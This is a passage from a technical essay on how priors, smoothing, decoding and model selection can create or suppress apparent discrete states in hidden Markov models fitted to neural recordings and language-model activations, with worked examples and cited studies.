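A Dirichlet prior can shorten or lengthen phases depending on where its pseudo-counts go, so readers can't infer its effect from the name alone. Suppose a two-state model has 90 stays and 10 departures in one row, which gives a self-transition probability of 0.90. Adding 10 pseudo-counts to each entry lowers it to 100/120, or 0.83, while adding all 20 to the diagonal raises it to 110/120, or 0.92. Equal pseudo-counts shorten phases by pulling the row towards equal probabilities, whereas extra weight on the diagonal, known as stickiness, lengthens them.

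For models of protein motion with thousands of states, Bowman adds a pseudo-count of $1/N$ to every entry of the transition count matrix, where $N$ is the number of states (*LiveCoMS Roundtable*, Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Each row therefore gains one imaginary transition in total, which hardly changes a row with 500 recorded transitions. But if a state has only five recorded transitions, all to itself, its self-transition probability falls from 1 to about 0.83.

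*A sticky Poisson Hidden Markov Model for solving the problem of over-segmentation* (Li and La Camera, 2025) tests a prior that puts extra weight on the diagonal of the transition matrix. For a model with five states, the prior adds 3.6 pseudo-counts to each diagonal entry and 0.1 to each of the others. Under the prior alone, the most probable value of each self-transition probability is 0.9. If a state has 1,000 recorded transitions, 600 of them to itself, the prior raises its estimated self-transition probability only from 0.600 to 0.601.

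In a long recording, a prior of fixed size therefore has little effect on the fitted transition matrix. The decoder still smooths the state sequence, because the pseudo-counts enter once per row while the fitted matrix enters at every decoding step. A recording ten times as long gives a better estimate of $a$, but a four-step visit in it is still supported by only four readings, and at $a=0.9$ the visit still lowers the path's log transition probability by 4.4 nats. So a researcher can truthfully report a weak prior even though the decoder has removed most of the short phases.

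### Forcing states to persist

Stickiness addresses over-segmentation, which can occur when a model has more states than the data need and divides one real state into several near-copies. Suppose a real state has a self-transition probability of 0.95, and the model splits it evenly into two identical copies. Each copy then has a 0.475 probability of going to itself and the same probability of going to the other. A phase that should last 20 steps on average becomes a rapid alternation between two labels, each lasting about 1.9 steps at a time.

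Li and La Camera found this kind of rapid switching in recordings of neurons in the taste cortex of rats. They compared three versions of an HMM with Poisson spike counts, in which each state is a set of firing rates. One had no prior on the transitions, one had the Dirichlet prior above, and the third, the sticky Poisson HMM, required every self-transition probability to be at least 0.8. If the sticky version's fit settles on a lower value, the algorithm returns to the last transition matrix that met the requirement, shuffles the firing rates among the states and tries again, though it may never converge.

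On one recording, BIC selected eight states for the plain model, seven for the model with the Dirichlet prior and three for the sticky model. The first two models switched states very rapidly when decoded, but the sticky model did not. The Dirichlet prior probably made so little difference because it was small relative to the data. A typical session had about 10,000 bins of 50 milliseconds (about 36 trials of 14 seconds), while the prior added only six pseudo-counts to each row of the transition matrix for a seven-state model.

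Li and La Camera consider the three-state model the only sensible description of that recording, partly from looking at the decoded trials. But the 0.8 threshold for self-transition probabilities had limited the choice of models before any BIC scores were compared. Every plain or Dirichlet model with four or more states had at least one self-transition probability below the threshold, and the sticky algorithm converged only with three states or fewer.

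Li and La Camera set the threshold at $1-dt/\langle T\rangle$, where $dt$ is the bin length and $\langle T\rangle$ is the expected mean duration of a state. With 50-millisecond bins, a threshold of 0.8 means that every state lasts at least 250 milliseconds on average. They have an independent reason to expect this, because cortical neurons fire so irregularly, even at a constant rate, that a rate change lasting a few tens of milliseconds would be very hard to detect. They also cite typical durations of 300 to 1,000 milliseconds, but those come from earlier HMM analyses, and using them to set the threshold makes agreement with that work less informative. There is no comparable evidence for language-model activations. With one vector per sentence, a threshold of 0.8 would require states to last at least five sentences on average, and it is hard to see what would justify that number in advance.

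Stickiness helps when states do persist. Li and La Camera simulated 72 recordings of ten neurons with between 2 and 25 states, then repeated this with twenty neurons. With twenty neurons, the sticky model and BIC generally recovered the true number of states. With ten, they tended to find too few when there were 20 or more. The simulated self-transition probabilities all lay between 0.8 and 1, the range that the algorithm enforces, so the results are evidence about performance when the assumption is correct. Li and La Camera had to lower the 0.8 threshold for data from a simulated spiking network, where some real states were brief.

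A hard threshold also makes the method's failures visible. When Li and La Camera shuffled the time bins of their 72 simulated recordings, the sticky algorithm did not converge on any of them, whereas an ordinary HMM would usually have returned some states. This is a useful safeguard against data with no persistence, but a drifting continuous series could still pass. For example, the sign of an AR(1) process with $\varphi=0.9$ stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.86.

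### Removing short states afterwards

Other researchers discard brief states after fitting, without changing the fit itself. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2015, *Dynamics of multi-stable states during ongoing and evoked cortical activity*) fitted HMMs with 10 to 20 states and 1-millisecond bins to the activity of rat taste cortex before a taste arrived. They took the model with the highest likelihood and kept only the states whose probability stayed above 80% for at least 50 milliseconds. This left three to seven states per recording, with a mean of 4.8.

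Each fitted model had at least ten states, so on average more than half of them were left out of the results. The number of states in such a study depends heavily on the rule, but the durations probably depend on it much less. The durations Mazzucato and colleagues reported were roughly exponential with a mean of 717 milliseconds, and in an exponential distribution with that mean, only about 7% of visits last less than 50 milliseconds. The rule could account for the long average only if brief visits had been far more common than this distribution implies.

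The 80% requirement also affects when transitions are recorded. Mazzucato and colleagues compared state transitions with sudden changes in the firing of single neurons and found that the transitions tended to come at the same time as these changes or up to 200 milliseconds after them. They warned against concluding that single neurons lead, because waiting for the probability to pass 80% makes the recorded time of a transition later. A researcher who applied the same rule to a language model could wrongly conclude that a word or a feature triggers a change of state that had already begun.

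Li and La Camera point out that the minimum-duration rule has little use in the Poisson models, because a single 50-millisecond bin already satisfies it. In general, then, a minimum duration has to be stated relative to the sampling interval.

### Geometric phase lengths

In an ordinary HMM, the probability that a phase lasts exactly $L$ steps is

$$P(L)=a^{L-1}(1-a).$$

This is a geometric distribution, the discrete counterpart of the exponential. Its mean is $1/(1-a)$, but its most common value is always a single step. It is also memoryless, so a phase that has lasted 50 steps is no more likely to end at the next step than one that has just begun. Many real activities don't work like this. A person copying out a proof, for example, needs some minimum time and is more likely to finish after an hour than after a minute.

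A histogram of decoded phase lengths is a poor test of the geometric assumption. The decoder removes many brief visits, so even data from a true HMM can give a histogram that peaks well above one step. Checking the assumption requires a model that allows other distributions of phase length.

One way to get such a model is to replace each state with a chain of copies that produce the same kind of reading and that the model must pass through in order. *Explicit-Duration Markov Switching Models* (2019) shows that the total time spent in the chain follows a negative binomial distribution. With five copies, each with a self-transition probability of 0.5, a phase lasts at least 5 steps and 10 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. A geometric distribution with the same mean has a standard deviation of 9.5. This suggests another source of surplus states, since an ordinary HMM can use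 near-copies of one real state to imitate a duration that isn't geometric.

A hidden semi-Markov model represents duration directly. In the version that *Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2012) describes, the model draws a duration each time it enters a state, stays there for that long and then moves to a different state by a Markov transition. Inference takes longer because the number of basic operations grows as $T^2N+TN^2$ for a sequence of length $T$ with $N$ states, compared with $TN^2$ for an HMM. For 1,000 steps and ten states, that is about 100 times as many operations.

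A hidden semi-Markov model need not have more parameters than an ordinary HMM. *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) counts one duration parameter per state for a Poisson distribution shifted to start at one step, which gives the same total as an ordinary HMM. A shifted negative binomial has two per state. It becomes geometric when its shape parameter is 1 and approaches the shifted Poisson as that parameter grows, so the fitted value indicates whether geometric durations are adequate. A distribution with a separate probability for every length up to 50 steps has 49 parameters per state, and a short recording is unlikely to contain enough data to estimate them.

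Semi-Markov models still assume discrete states, and they can suppress brief phases even more strongly than an HMM. If phases last 20 steps on average, a one-step phase has probability 0.05 under an HMM's geometric distribution (a penalty of 3 nats) and $e^{-19}$ under a shifted Poisson with the same mean (a penalty of 19 nats). If the fitted phases have similar lengths, that similarity may reflect the chosen duration distribution as much as the data.

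### Why merged values have memory

The Markov assumption also requires that earlier states don't help predict the next state once the current one is known. This usually fails when each state groups together several finer values, even if the finer values themselves form a Markov process.

*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates a theorem of Kemeny and Snell that gives a condition under which grouping states preserves the Markov property. For every pair of groups, all states in the first must have the same total probability of moving into the second. The example is the weather in the Land of Oz, which is sunny, rainy or snowy. Rain and snow are equally likely to give way to sun, so an observer can merge them into "bad weather" and still have a Markov chain. If snow instead usually lasted for days and rain for only one, a third day of bad weather would suggest snow, and therefore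 a fourth bad day. The label "bad" would then leave out information about the past that helps predict the next day's weather.

*Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) describes cases where a merged chain stays Markov as "rare scenarios", and notes that for some chains no grouping keeps the Markov property except the trivial ones that merge all states or none. Kolen's doubling example, whose three labels formed an exact Markov chain, was one of the rare cases. In general, the merged labels are the output of an HMM whose hidden states are the finer values, as *Geometric Aspects of Data-Processing of Markov Chains* (2022) explains.

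The same happens with continuous values. In the AR(1) sign sequence with $\varphi=0.9$, neighbouring signs match with probability 0.856. But the next sign is plus with probability 0.88 after two pluses, and only 0.69 after a minus and then a plus. (These two probabilities come from the standard formula for the probability that three correlated Gaussian values are all positive.) A series that has just crossed zero is probably still close to it and may easily cross back, so the earlier sign helps predict the next one.

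### The Chapman-Kolmogorov test

If a sequence of labels is a first-order Markov chain, its one-step transition matrix determines the transition probabilities over any longer interval. For two steps, we add up the probabilities of every possible state in between, which amounts to multiplying the matrix by itself. In general,

$$T(k)=T(1)^k.$$

The Chapman-Kolmogorov test compares the two sides. In the usual procedure, as described in *Log-periodic oscillations as real-time signatures of hierarchical dynamics in proteins* (2023), the researcher estimates the left side directly from pairs of labels $k$ steps apart and computes the right side by raising the one-step matrix to the $k$th power.

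If the AR(1) signs at $\varphi=0.9$ formed a first-order chain, they would match two steps apart whenever the sign stayed the same twice or switched twice, which has probability $0.856^2+0.144^2=0.754$. The process's actual correlation two steps apart is $0.9^2=0.81$, so the exact probability of matching signs is $1-\arccos(0.81)/\pi=0.80$. The gap grows over longer intervals.

| Steps apart | Same sign, predicted by the chain | Same sign, true value | Implied timescale, in steps |
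|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.754 | 0.801 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.592 | 0.701 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.517 | 0.613 | 6.7 |

The last column shows a related check, the implied timescale. This is the time over which the influence of the chain's starting state decays, calculated as $-k/\ln|\lambda(k)|$, where $\lambda(k)$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of $T(k)$. (With two equally common labels, $\lambda(k)$ is twice the probability of a match, minus 1.) For a Markov chain, the implied timescale is the same at every interval. Here it rises slowly towards 9.5 steps, the true timescale of the AR(1) process, a pattern that *Projected and Hidden Markov Models for calculating kinetics and metastable states* (2013) describes for systems divided into discrete states. Constant timescales are consistent with the Markov assumption, but *Exploring the free energy gain of phase separation via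 Markov State Modeling* (2017) notes that they are not a strict test, and uses the full comparison as well.

Researchers who simulate proteins routinely use both checks. They cluster snapshots of a molecule into states and build a Markov state model by counting transitions over a chosen interval, the lag time. O'Connor and Huang explain in the roundtable that reducing a molecule to discrete states introduces memory, so the model is valid only if the lag time is long enough for that memory to fade. Zuckerman writes there that the Markov assumption is "never precisely satisfied", so the practical question is how large the error is.

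A longer lag time makes the test easier to pass because it brings the labels closer to independence, and independent labels always pass. This effect has little to do with states. If we keep only every tenth AR(1) sign, the labels are nearly independent, and the gap between prediction and truth over two of the new steps is 0.013, down from 0.046 in the original series. Bowman says his group uses the timescale check mostly to reject very bad models, which seems reasonable.

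He also observes that dividing a large state into smaller ones improves a model's account of how fast a molecule moves, because each smaller state conceals less variation. He wants predictions, so 50,000 states are mainly an inconvenience to him. They are a serious difficulty for anyone who intends to report the number of states as a finding, because merging states creates memory, a dependence on earlier states, and adding states reduces it again.

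Failing the test does not show that discrete states are absent, either. A two-state Markov chain with $a=0.9$ fails it if the labels are wrong 10% of the time, independently at each step. Neighbouring labels then match with probability 0.756, from which a first-order chain predicts that labels two steps apart match with probability 0.631. The true probability is 0.705, a larger discrepancy than the AR(1) signs produce.

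Pooling texts can also cause a failure, even when every text is perfectly Markov. Suppose half the texts in a collection have a self-transition probability of 0.6 and half have 0.95. A single matrix fitted to all of them has a self-transition probability of 0.775 and predicts a 0.651 probability of being in the same state two steps later, but the true average is 0.713. Pooling is hard to avoid with language models because one text is seldom long enough to estimate these probabilities precisely. With 100 labelled sentences, the standard error of a probability near 0.8 is about 0.04 even if the pairs are independent, which is nearly as large as the AR(1) gap of 0.046.

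Protein researchers usually assign states by clustering, without using the transition matrix. An HMM decoder, however, uses its transition matrix to choose the labels, so testing whether they follow a Markov chain is partly circular. In the raw AR(1) signs, one-step excursions such as plus, minus, plus start at 4.4% of steps, compared with 2.1% for a first-order chain with the same $p_{\text{stay}}$. This excess is part of the evidence against the Markov assumption, but a decoder whose transition matrix has a large diagonal removes brief excursions.

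Decoding can also make a true Markov chain look non-Markov. Such a chain has many one-step phases, and once the decoder removes them, the remaining durations are no longer geometric. The effect on the test may be tiny. If two labels each persist with probability 0.95 per step and every phase lasts at least two steps, labels two steps apart match with probability 0.900, while a Markov chain with the same persistence would give 0.905.

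A fairer standard is the gap between $T(k)$ and $T(1)^k$ in labels decoded from simulated data. To measure it, the researcher generates sequences from the fitted HMM and decodes them with the same pipeline. A clearly larger gap in the network's labels is evidence against the fitted model. If the gaps are similar, the next step is to decode AR(1) series with matching correlations in the same way, because labels from a drifting series may match the HMM's gap just as closely.

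## Smoothing applied before the state model

Decoding a series with all transitions equally probable removes the transition matrix's contribution to phase length but leaves persistence that was already in the series. Some of that persistence may come from the network, but researchers also add persistence when they smooth a recording, compute features over sliding windows, or train an encoder to give neighbouring time steps similar outputs.

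### Averaging white noise

White noise is a series of independent random values, so runs of one sign last 2 steps on average. Suppose a researcher replaces each value with the mean of that value and the nine before it. Neighbouring means have nine of their ten values in common, so the correlation between them is 0.9. In general, means over $w$ steps that lie $k$ steps apart have a correlation of

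$$\rho_k=1-\frac{k}{w}\quad\text{for }k<w,$$

and no correlation at longer distances. The formula for the sign of an AR(1) process needs only the correlation between two neighbouring Gaussian values, so it applies here too. It gives a $p_{\text{stay}}$ of $1-\arccos(0.9)/\pi=0.856$ and an average run of 7 steps.

| Averaging window, in steps | Correlation between neighbours | $p_{\text{stay}}$ | Average run, in steps |
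|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no averaging) | 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 9.9 |
| 40 | 0.975 | 0.93 | 14.0 |

Statisticians call this the Slutsky-Yule effect, after Eugen Slutsky and Udny Yule, who showed in the 1920s that averaging or summing random values can produce waves that look like real cycles.

For wide windows $\arccos(1-1/w)\approx\sqrt{2/w}$, so the mean run length is about $2.2\sqrt{w}$ steps, and making the window four times as wide only doubles it. The moving average still jitters when it is close to zero, which produces many short runs. An HMM decoder tends to remove these, so its phases would probably be longer than the runs in the table.

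Many neuroscientists smooth with a Gaussian kernel instead, a weighted average whose weights follow a bell curve. If the curve has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ steps, smoothed white noise has a correlation of $e^{-k^2/4\sigma^2}$ between values $k$ steps apart, and its average run is about $4.4\sigma$ steps. Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2022), in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis*, smoothed a monkey's neural activity with such a kernel, using 1-millisecond bins and a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds. Although they were not looking for discrete states, the same kernel applied to white noise would produce runs averaging 178 milliseconds, and a rule that discards states shorter than 50 milliseconds would probably keep most of these runs.

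Gaussian-process smoothing has a similar effect. The researcher assumes a smooth underlying curve with a length scale $\ell$, often by giving values $k$ steps apart a correlation of $e^{-k^2/2\ell^2}$. Curves drawn from this prior cross their mean every $\pi\ell$ steps on average. The smoothness of the result partly reflects the data if the researcher estimates $\ell$ from them, but it comes mostly from the prior if $\ell$ is fixed in advance and the readings are noisy.

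### Overlapping windows

Overlapping windows can add persistence even without averaging the readings inside them. *Dynamic neural states underpin motor symptom severity in Parkinson's disease* fitted an HMM to brain recordings from five patients. It described each time point by the 15 readings around it on each of four channels, a technique called time-delay embedding. At 250 readings a second, each window spans 60 milliseconds, and consecutive windows share 14 of their 15 readings on each channel.

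A state in such a model can be a pattern of covariance, such as "loud on every channel". The loudness of a window depends on the sum of its squared readings. Consecutive windows share 14 of their 15 readings, so for white noise the correlation between their sums is 14/15, or 0.93. A single large artefact stays in the window for 15 steps, so it could appear as a 60-millisecond phase.

Overlap also makes the HMM overcount evidence, because it treats the windows within a state as independent even though each reading appears in 15 of them. Suppose two states differ only in loudness, and a reading's log-likelihood is 0.5 nats higher under one of them. That reading then contributes 7.5 nats in total. In a two-state model with a self-transition probability of 0.9, switching to the other state and back lowers a path's log probability by only 4.4 nats compared with staying put. The inferred states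 therefore depend less on the transition matrix and more on the window width.

Masaracchia, Fredes and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in *Dissecting unsupervised learning through hidden Markov modeling in electrophysiological data*, which compares an autoregressive HMM, whose states are prediction rules, with a delay-embedded HMM. Changing the strength of the prior on staying in a state greatly changed how often the autoregressive model switched states, but the delay-embedded model responded more to the choice of window. In some fits to recordings of 50,000 readings, they set the prior's strength parameter to 10,000, far more than the few pseudo-counts that Li and La Camera used.

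Masaracchia and colleagues mainly wanted to learn which features of a signal determine the states. They simulated oscillations whose frequency and amplitude followed independent, continuous random walks, so the signals had no discrete states. Both models divided the signals into states by frequency. In the best fits, the state probabilities explained up to 90% of the variance in frequency, compared with about 1% for randomly assigned states. Neither model tracked amplitude better than random states did, although both could follow large changes in amplitude when the frequency was fairly steady.

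When the correlation between two channels rose and fell, the autoregressive model's states mainly tracked frequency, while the delay-embedded model's states tracked the correlation. The same signals therefore gave two different sets of states, and a researcher who fitted only one model would not have seen the other set.

On recordings from a mouse's hippocampus, the delay-embedded model assigned one state a probability close to 1 at about 90% of time points, while the autoregressive model did so at fewer than 20%. Masaracchia and colleagues attribute the autoregressive model's uncertainty to its greater sensitivity to detail in the signal. Overlap between the delay-embedded model's windows probably also contributes to the difference, since each reading entered 11 windows in the fit they show. A confident posterior from overlapping windows is therefore weak evidence that the states are distinct.

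Both models, given no information about the task, found states whose probability changed around when human volunteers pressed a button. Masaracchia and colleagues conclude that neither HMM is a biophysical model and that each gives a different view of the data. Vidaurre, Masaracchia and colleagues (2023), in *The Gaussian-Linear Hidden Markov model*, take the same position and treat the prior on staying in a state as a way to control the complexity of the description. This seems reasonable for a description, but it does not support a claim about how many states a brain or a network has.

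### Encoders trained on nearby moments

Schneider and colleagues developed CEBRA, a method that trains a neural network to compress recordings into a few dimensions. It learns by contrast. For each reference moment $x$, the researcher supplies one positive partner $y_+$, which should end up close to it, and $n$ negative examples $y_i$, which should end up further away. Training minimises the average of

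$$-\psi(x,y_+)+\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\psi(x,y_i)},$$

where $\psi$ measures the similarity of two moments after encoding. The left-hand term pulls partners together, and the right-hand term prevents the encoder from placing everything at the same point.

Time enters this formula only through the rule for choosing $y_+$. When researchers guide CEBRA by behaviour, the partner $y_+$ might be a moment when the animal was in a similar position. In the time-only mode, time alone determines the pairs. If partners come from nearby moments, the term $-\psi(x,y_+)$ favours an encoding that changes slowly.

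This training can produce persistence from white noise if the encoder receives overlapping windows of the recording. An encoder that receives one step at a time cannot do so on new data, because one independent value carries no information about the next. It could only memorise its training pairs. But CEBRA, as *BRAID* (2025) explains, encodes a small window at a time. Neighbouring windows share most of their readings, so the encoder can place their encodings close together by learning something like a moving average. Schneider and colleagues note that an uninformative encoding has a loss of about $\log n$. With overlapping windows, a loss below that level could come from the shared readings alone.

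The results suggest that CEBRA also finds real structure. When Schneider and colleagues applied the time-only mode to recordings from a rat running along a 1.6-metre track, the encoding resembled one trained on the rat's position. Position is a good check because the time-only encoder was trained without it. But position is continuous, so phases decoded from this encoding could again be just stretches of track.

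They also shuffled the position labels. The median error in decoding position was 5.8 centimetres with the correct position and direction labels and 44.7 centimetres with shuffled labels, which shows that the neural activity carries information about position. This comparison does not measure how much persistence the time-only training adds. Measuring that requires choosing partners without regard to time, as one study of language-model reasoning does.

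### Slow features in language models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary SAEs treat tokens as unrelated and therefore find too many features tied to single words, such as "The" at the start of a sentence. In "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy", the topic of plant biology lasts the whole sentence, but only "plants" is a plural noun.

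Their temporal SAE reserves 20% of its features for slow, high-level content. Besides reconstructing the activations, it has to minimise a contrastive term. For text $i$ in a batch, one half of that term is

$$-\log\frac{\exp s(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(i)})}{\sum_j \exp s(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(j)})},$$

where $z_t$ holds the high-level features at token $t$ and $s$ is cosine similarity. The numerator rewards features that stay similar from one token to the next. The denominator penalises similarity to the other texts in the batch, so the features cannot simply stay constant everywhere.

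Bhalla and colleagues compared this with a Matryoshka SAE, which has the same 20:80 split and a similar reconstruction loss but no temporal term. In two small language models, they measured the largest one-token change in each active feature relative to the change in the activations, so lower scores mean smoother features.

| Language model | Features | Temporal SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
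| Pythia-160m | High-level | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-160m | Low-level | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Pythia-160m | All | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2-2b | High-level | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2-2b | Low-level | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2-2b | All | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The temporal term made the high-level features smoother and the low-level ones less smooth, while the overall score hardly changed. It seems to have separated slow-changing features from fast-changing ones more than it slowed the features overall. The encoder processes each token's vector separately, so unlike a moving average it cannot blend neighbouring tokens. Any persistence that its features show on new text must therefore already exist in the activations.

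This selection still matters for a state model. Suppose an activation vector has 100 independent directions of equal variance. One is an AR(1) process with a coefficient of 0.95, and the rest are white noise. A feature trained to change slowly will follow the AR(1) direction, and its sign will last about 10 steps at a time. The network does contain something slow, but it would be misleading to report that the network's state lasts 10 steps, because 99% of the variance has no persistence.

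Small datasets also carry the risk of finding a direction that fits an arbitrary pattern. If a text has 100 sentences and each sentence vector has 2,304 entries, as in Gemma 2-2b, the vectors are almost certainly linearly independent. For any 100 values we choose, we can then find a direction that assigns those values to the sentences, such as +1 for the first half of the text and −1 for the second. Training on large collections of text and testing on new text guards against this.

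Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts, including a letter from Charles Darwin and a mathematics question, and plotted the most active features. They report "clear phase transitions" between the texts. Because the text really does change at the joins, the feature changes there are good evidence that the features respond to content. The high-level features also identified the subject of exam questions better than ordinary SAE features, although training used no subject labels.

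Replacing the contrastive term with a plain penalty on the squared change between tokens made the high-level features less smooth and less informative about subject. Pairing each token with a random one from up to about 25 tokens back left smoothness unchanged, but made it easier to identify from the features which question a token came from, and harder to identify its part of speech.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary SAEs, which have no temporal term, also make an assumption about time. They penalize active features at each token separately and sum the penalties, which is equivalent to a prior under which the features at different tokens are independent.

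They argue that this prior is a poor match for language models. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew as a text went on, whereas it stayed almost constant in artificial data with stationary statistics. The 500 preceding vectors could also account for up to 80% of the variance of a token's vector. Any 500 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would account for about 22%, so geometry explains only part of that figure.

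Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each vector $x_t$ into a predictable part and a novel part and minimises

$$\lVert x_t-D(z_{p,t}+z_{n,t})\rVert^2+\lambda R(z_{n,t}),$$

where $D$ is the dictionary and $R$ penalises active features. The penalty applies only to the novel code $z_n$, so it costs nothing to explain a vector through the predictable code $z_p$. An attention mechanism builds $z_p$ as a weighted average of encoded earlier tokens. This is closer to a moving average than the temporal SAE is, although the weights depend on content and can change abruptly.

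The predictable codes had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow half of the activations' frequency spectrum, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary SAEs. In 50 synthetic stories with clear event boundaries, the codes were much more similar within events than across them. That comparison needs a baseline, because tokens in the same event are also closer together. If we average white noise over 10 steps and cut it into arbitrary blocks of 20, the mean correlation is 0.39 within a block and 0.04 between neighbouring blocks. Comparing pairs of tokens the same distance apart, some within an event and some across a boundary, would separate the effect of events from that of proximity.

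The predictable part alone also accounted for only 11% to 17% of the variance, so phases found in it would describe a small share of how the activations vary. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that their own prior, which treats the novel codes as independent over time, is an assumption too.

Both papers make a good case that language has slow structure, and a researcher who wants to find topics or events can reasonably assume it. The assumption is a problem only when the researcher then reports the persistence of the resulting features as a discovery.

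A transformer can also do the averaging itself. If an attention head weighted all earlier tokens equally and their contributions were independent, its output would be a running mean. Around the hundredth token, each entry of that output would change sign only about once in 32 tokens. The network would be producing this persistence, but it would not indicate discrete states.

### Changing the smoothing

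A researcher can find out how much the preprocessing contributes by changing it and refitting the state model each time. For a moving average or a kernel, the researcher can try several widths, including no smoothing, and measure how long phases last in the original time steps.

Averaging over 10 steps lengthens same-sign runs in white noise from 2 steps to 7 on average. In an AR(1) process with a coefficient of 0.9, it lengthens them from 7 steps to 23, because it raises the correlation between neighbouring steps to 0.991. But in a noise-free signal that switches between two levels and stays at each for 100 steps on average, the same window removes only visits of about five steps or fewer and lengthens the average run by roughly a tenth. Phase lengths that barely change with the width of the smoothing window are therefore good evidence that the smoothing did not create the phases.

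If phases shorten when the smoothing is reduced, the smoothing may have produced them, or the states may be real and the less smoothed readings too noisy to decode. Applying the same smoothing widths to simulated data with known states and the same level of noise can show which explanation is more plausible.

For a trained encoder, the equivalent is to reduce the weight of the temporal term to zero in stages, retraining each time with the number of features and the state model unchanged. If the encoder takes windows as input, the researcher should also shorten them to a single step, since overlap between windows can preserve long phases even without the temporal term.

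Shuffling time steps is another check, provided that the researcher shuffles the raw vectors and then smooths them. White noise averaged over 10 steps has a $p_{\text{stay}}$ of 0.86. Shuffling before averaging leaves it at 0.86, but shuffling the averages lowers it to 0.50, which could be mistaken for evidence of persistence in the data.

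## Choosing the number of states

Every refit, whatever the smoothing, also needs a number of states, $K$. Researchers usually choose the value that minimises BIC:

$$\text{BIC}=-2\ln L+p\ln T,$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the fitted model, $p$ is its number of free parameters and $T$ is the number of observations.

With enough data, and under certain technical conditions, the model with the lowest BIC is the candidate most likely to be true. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) explain in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* that this assumes one of the candidates can represent the process that produced the data. If activations came from a three-state Gaussian HMM, BIC should select three states given enough data, although Pohle and colleagues note that statisticians had not fully proved this for HMMs. If the activations came from something else, there may be no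 true number of states, but BIC will still select one of the candidates.

### The effect of sample size

Suppose that splitting a state in two improves the fit by 0.01 nats per observation and adds 10 parameters. The split lowers BIC if

$$2\times0.01\times T>10\ln T,$$

and the two sides are equal at about 4,200 observations. BIC therefore rejects the split in a shorter recording and accepts it in a longer one, even though the process is the same. The chosen $K$ measures sample size as well as structure.

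This probably happened in a case study by Pohle and colleagues, who fitted HMMs to 25,103 hourly positions of a female muskox in Greenland. BIC fell by 4,841 from two states to three, by 1,791 from three to four, and by 517 from four to five, the largest number they tried. Two states in the five-state model had hardly any movement, averaging 3.4 and 10.8 metres an hour. The collar's error was about 10 metres, so Pohle and colleagues suspect that the division between these two states reflects changes in GPS error. Their scores imply that the fifth state raised the log-likelihood by about 0.013 nats per reading and added 13 parameters. At that rate, BIC favours the fifth state only above about 4,200 readings, or 175 days. A researcher with five months of data from the same animal would probably have stopped at four states.

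The break-even point also depends on how far the researcher has compressed the activations. In the switching model that Harrasse and colleagues use, each added regime in $d$ dimensions brings $d^2+d+d(d+1)/2$ parameters of its own and enlarges the transition matrix. Going from four regimes to five adds 26 parameters in three dimensions and 173 in ten. For the same gain of 0.01 nats, the fifth regime would need about 12,000 observations in three dimensions and 100,000 in ten. Overlapping windows lower the break-even point. If a model counts each reading 15 times, a gain of 0.01 nats becomes 0.15, and the 10-parameter split breaks even at about 170 observations.

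Comparing the BIC-chosen $K$ of two networks is therefore risky. A network that writes longer answers supplies more sentence vectors, and BIC can select more states for it for that reason alone. Fitting the readout model to the same number of sentences from each network removes this particular problem.

### Extra states that repair a misfit

A long recording matters more when extra states improve the fit, which they do whenever the model is wrong in a way that another state can partly correct. In the simulated potentials, for example, five states gave the best BIC even though there were two wells.

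Pohle and colleagues tested this with simulated data that always had two states. In the basic version, the readings in each state followed a gamma distribution (a skewed distribution for positive numbers), with a mean of 0.5 in one state and 4 in the other. Each state had a self-transition probability of 0.9. They then added one complication at a time and fitted ordinary gamma HMMs with two to five states, which did not model the complication. They simulated 100 data sets of 5,000 readings for each version.

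They compared BIC with two other scores. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) has a penalty of 2 per parameter, whereas BIC's is $\ln T$, about 8.5 for these data. The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) keeps BIC's penalty but replaces $L$ with the joint probability of the readings and the single most probable state path. The table gives the percentage of data sets in which each score selected two states.

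| What the fitted model ignored | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37 | 100 | 100 |
| Outliers in 0.5% of readings | 0 | 30 | 58 |
| A heavy tail in one state's readings | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Switching that depends on the time of day | 0 | 14 | 100 |
| Differences between individuals | 3 | 79 | 96 |
| Durations that are not geometric | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Switching that depends on the last two states | 0 | 2 | 92 |
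| Drift in the average reading within each state | 0 | 5 | 100 |

When BIC was wrong, it nearly always selected three states. Pohle and colleagues write that AIC and BIC mostly overestimated the number of states in all seven complicated versions, but BIC was right 79% of the time when the only complication was that individuals differed. The results depend on the severity of each complication and the length of the data. With fewer readings, BIC would presumably have selected two states more often.

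The heavy-tailed case shows most clearly how an extra state can compensate for a misfit. One gamma distribution could not match the readings in that state, but a mixture of two could come close. A two-state HMM with such a mixture is equivalent to a three-state HMM in which two of the states have identical outgoing transitions. A third state can therefore improve the score simply because it makes the distribution more flexible. When the durations were not geometric, the three-state fits had, on average, states with means of 0.54 and 0.47, where the true process had one state with a mean of 0.5.

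The last row is probably the most relevant to neural networks, because the content of a text may well make activations drift within a state. In that row, two real states with drifting averages were counted as three in 95% of data sets.

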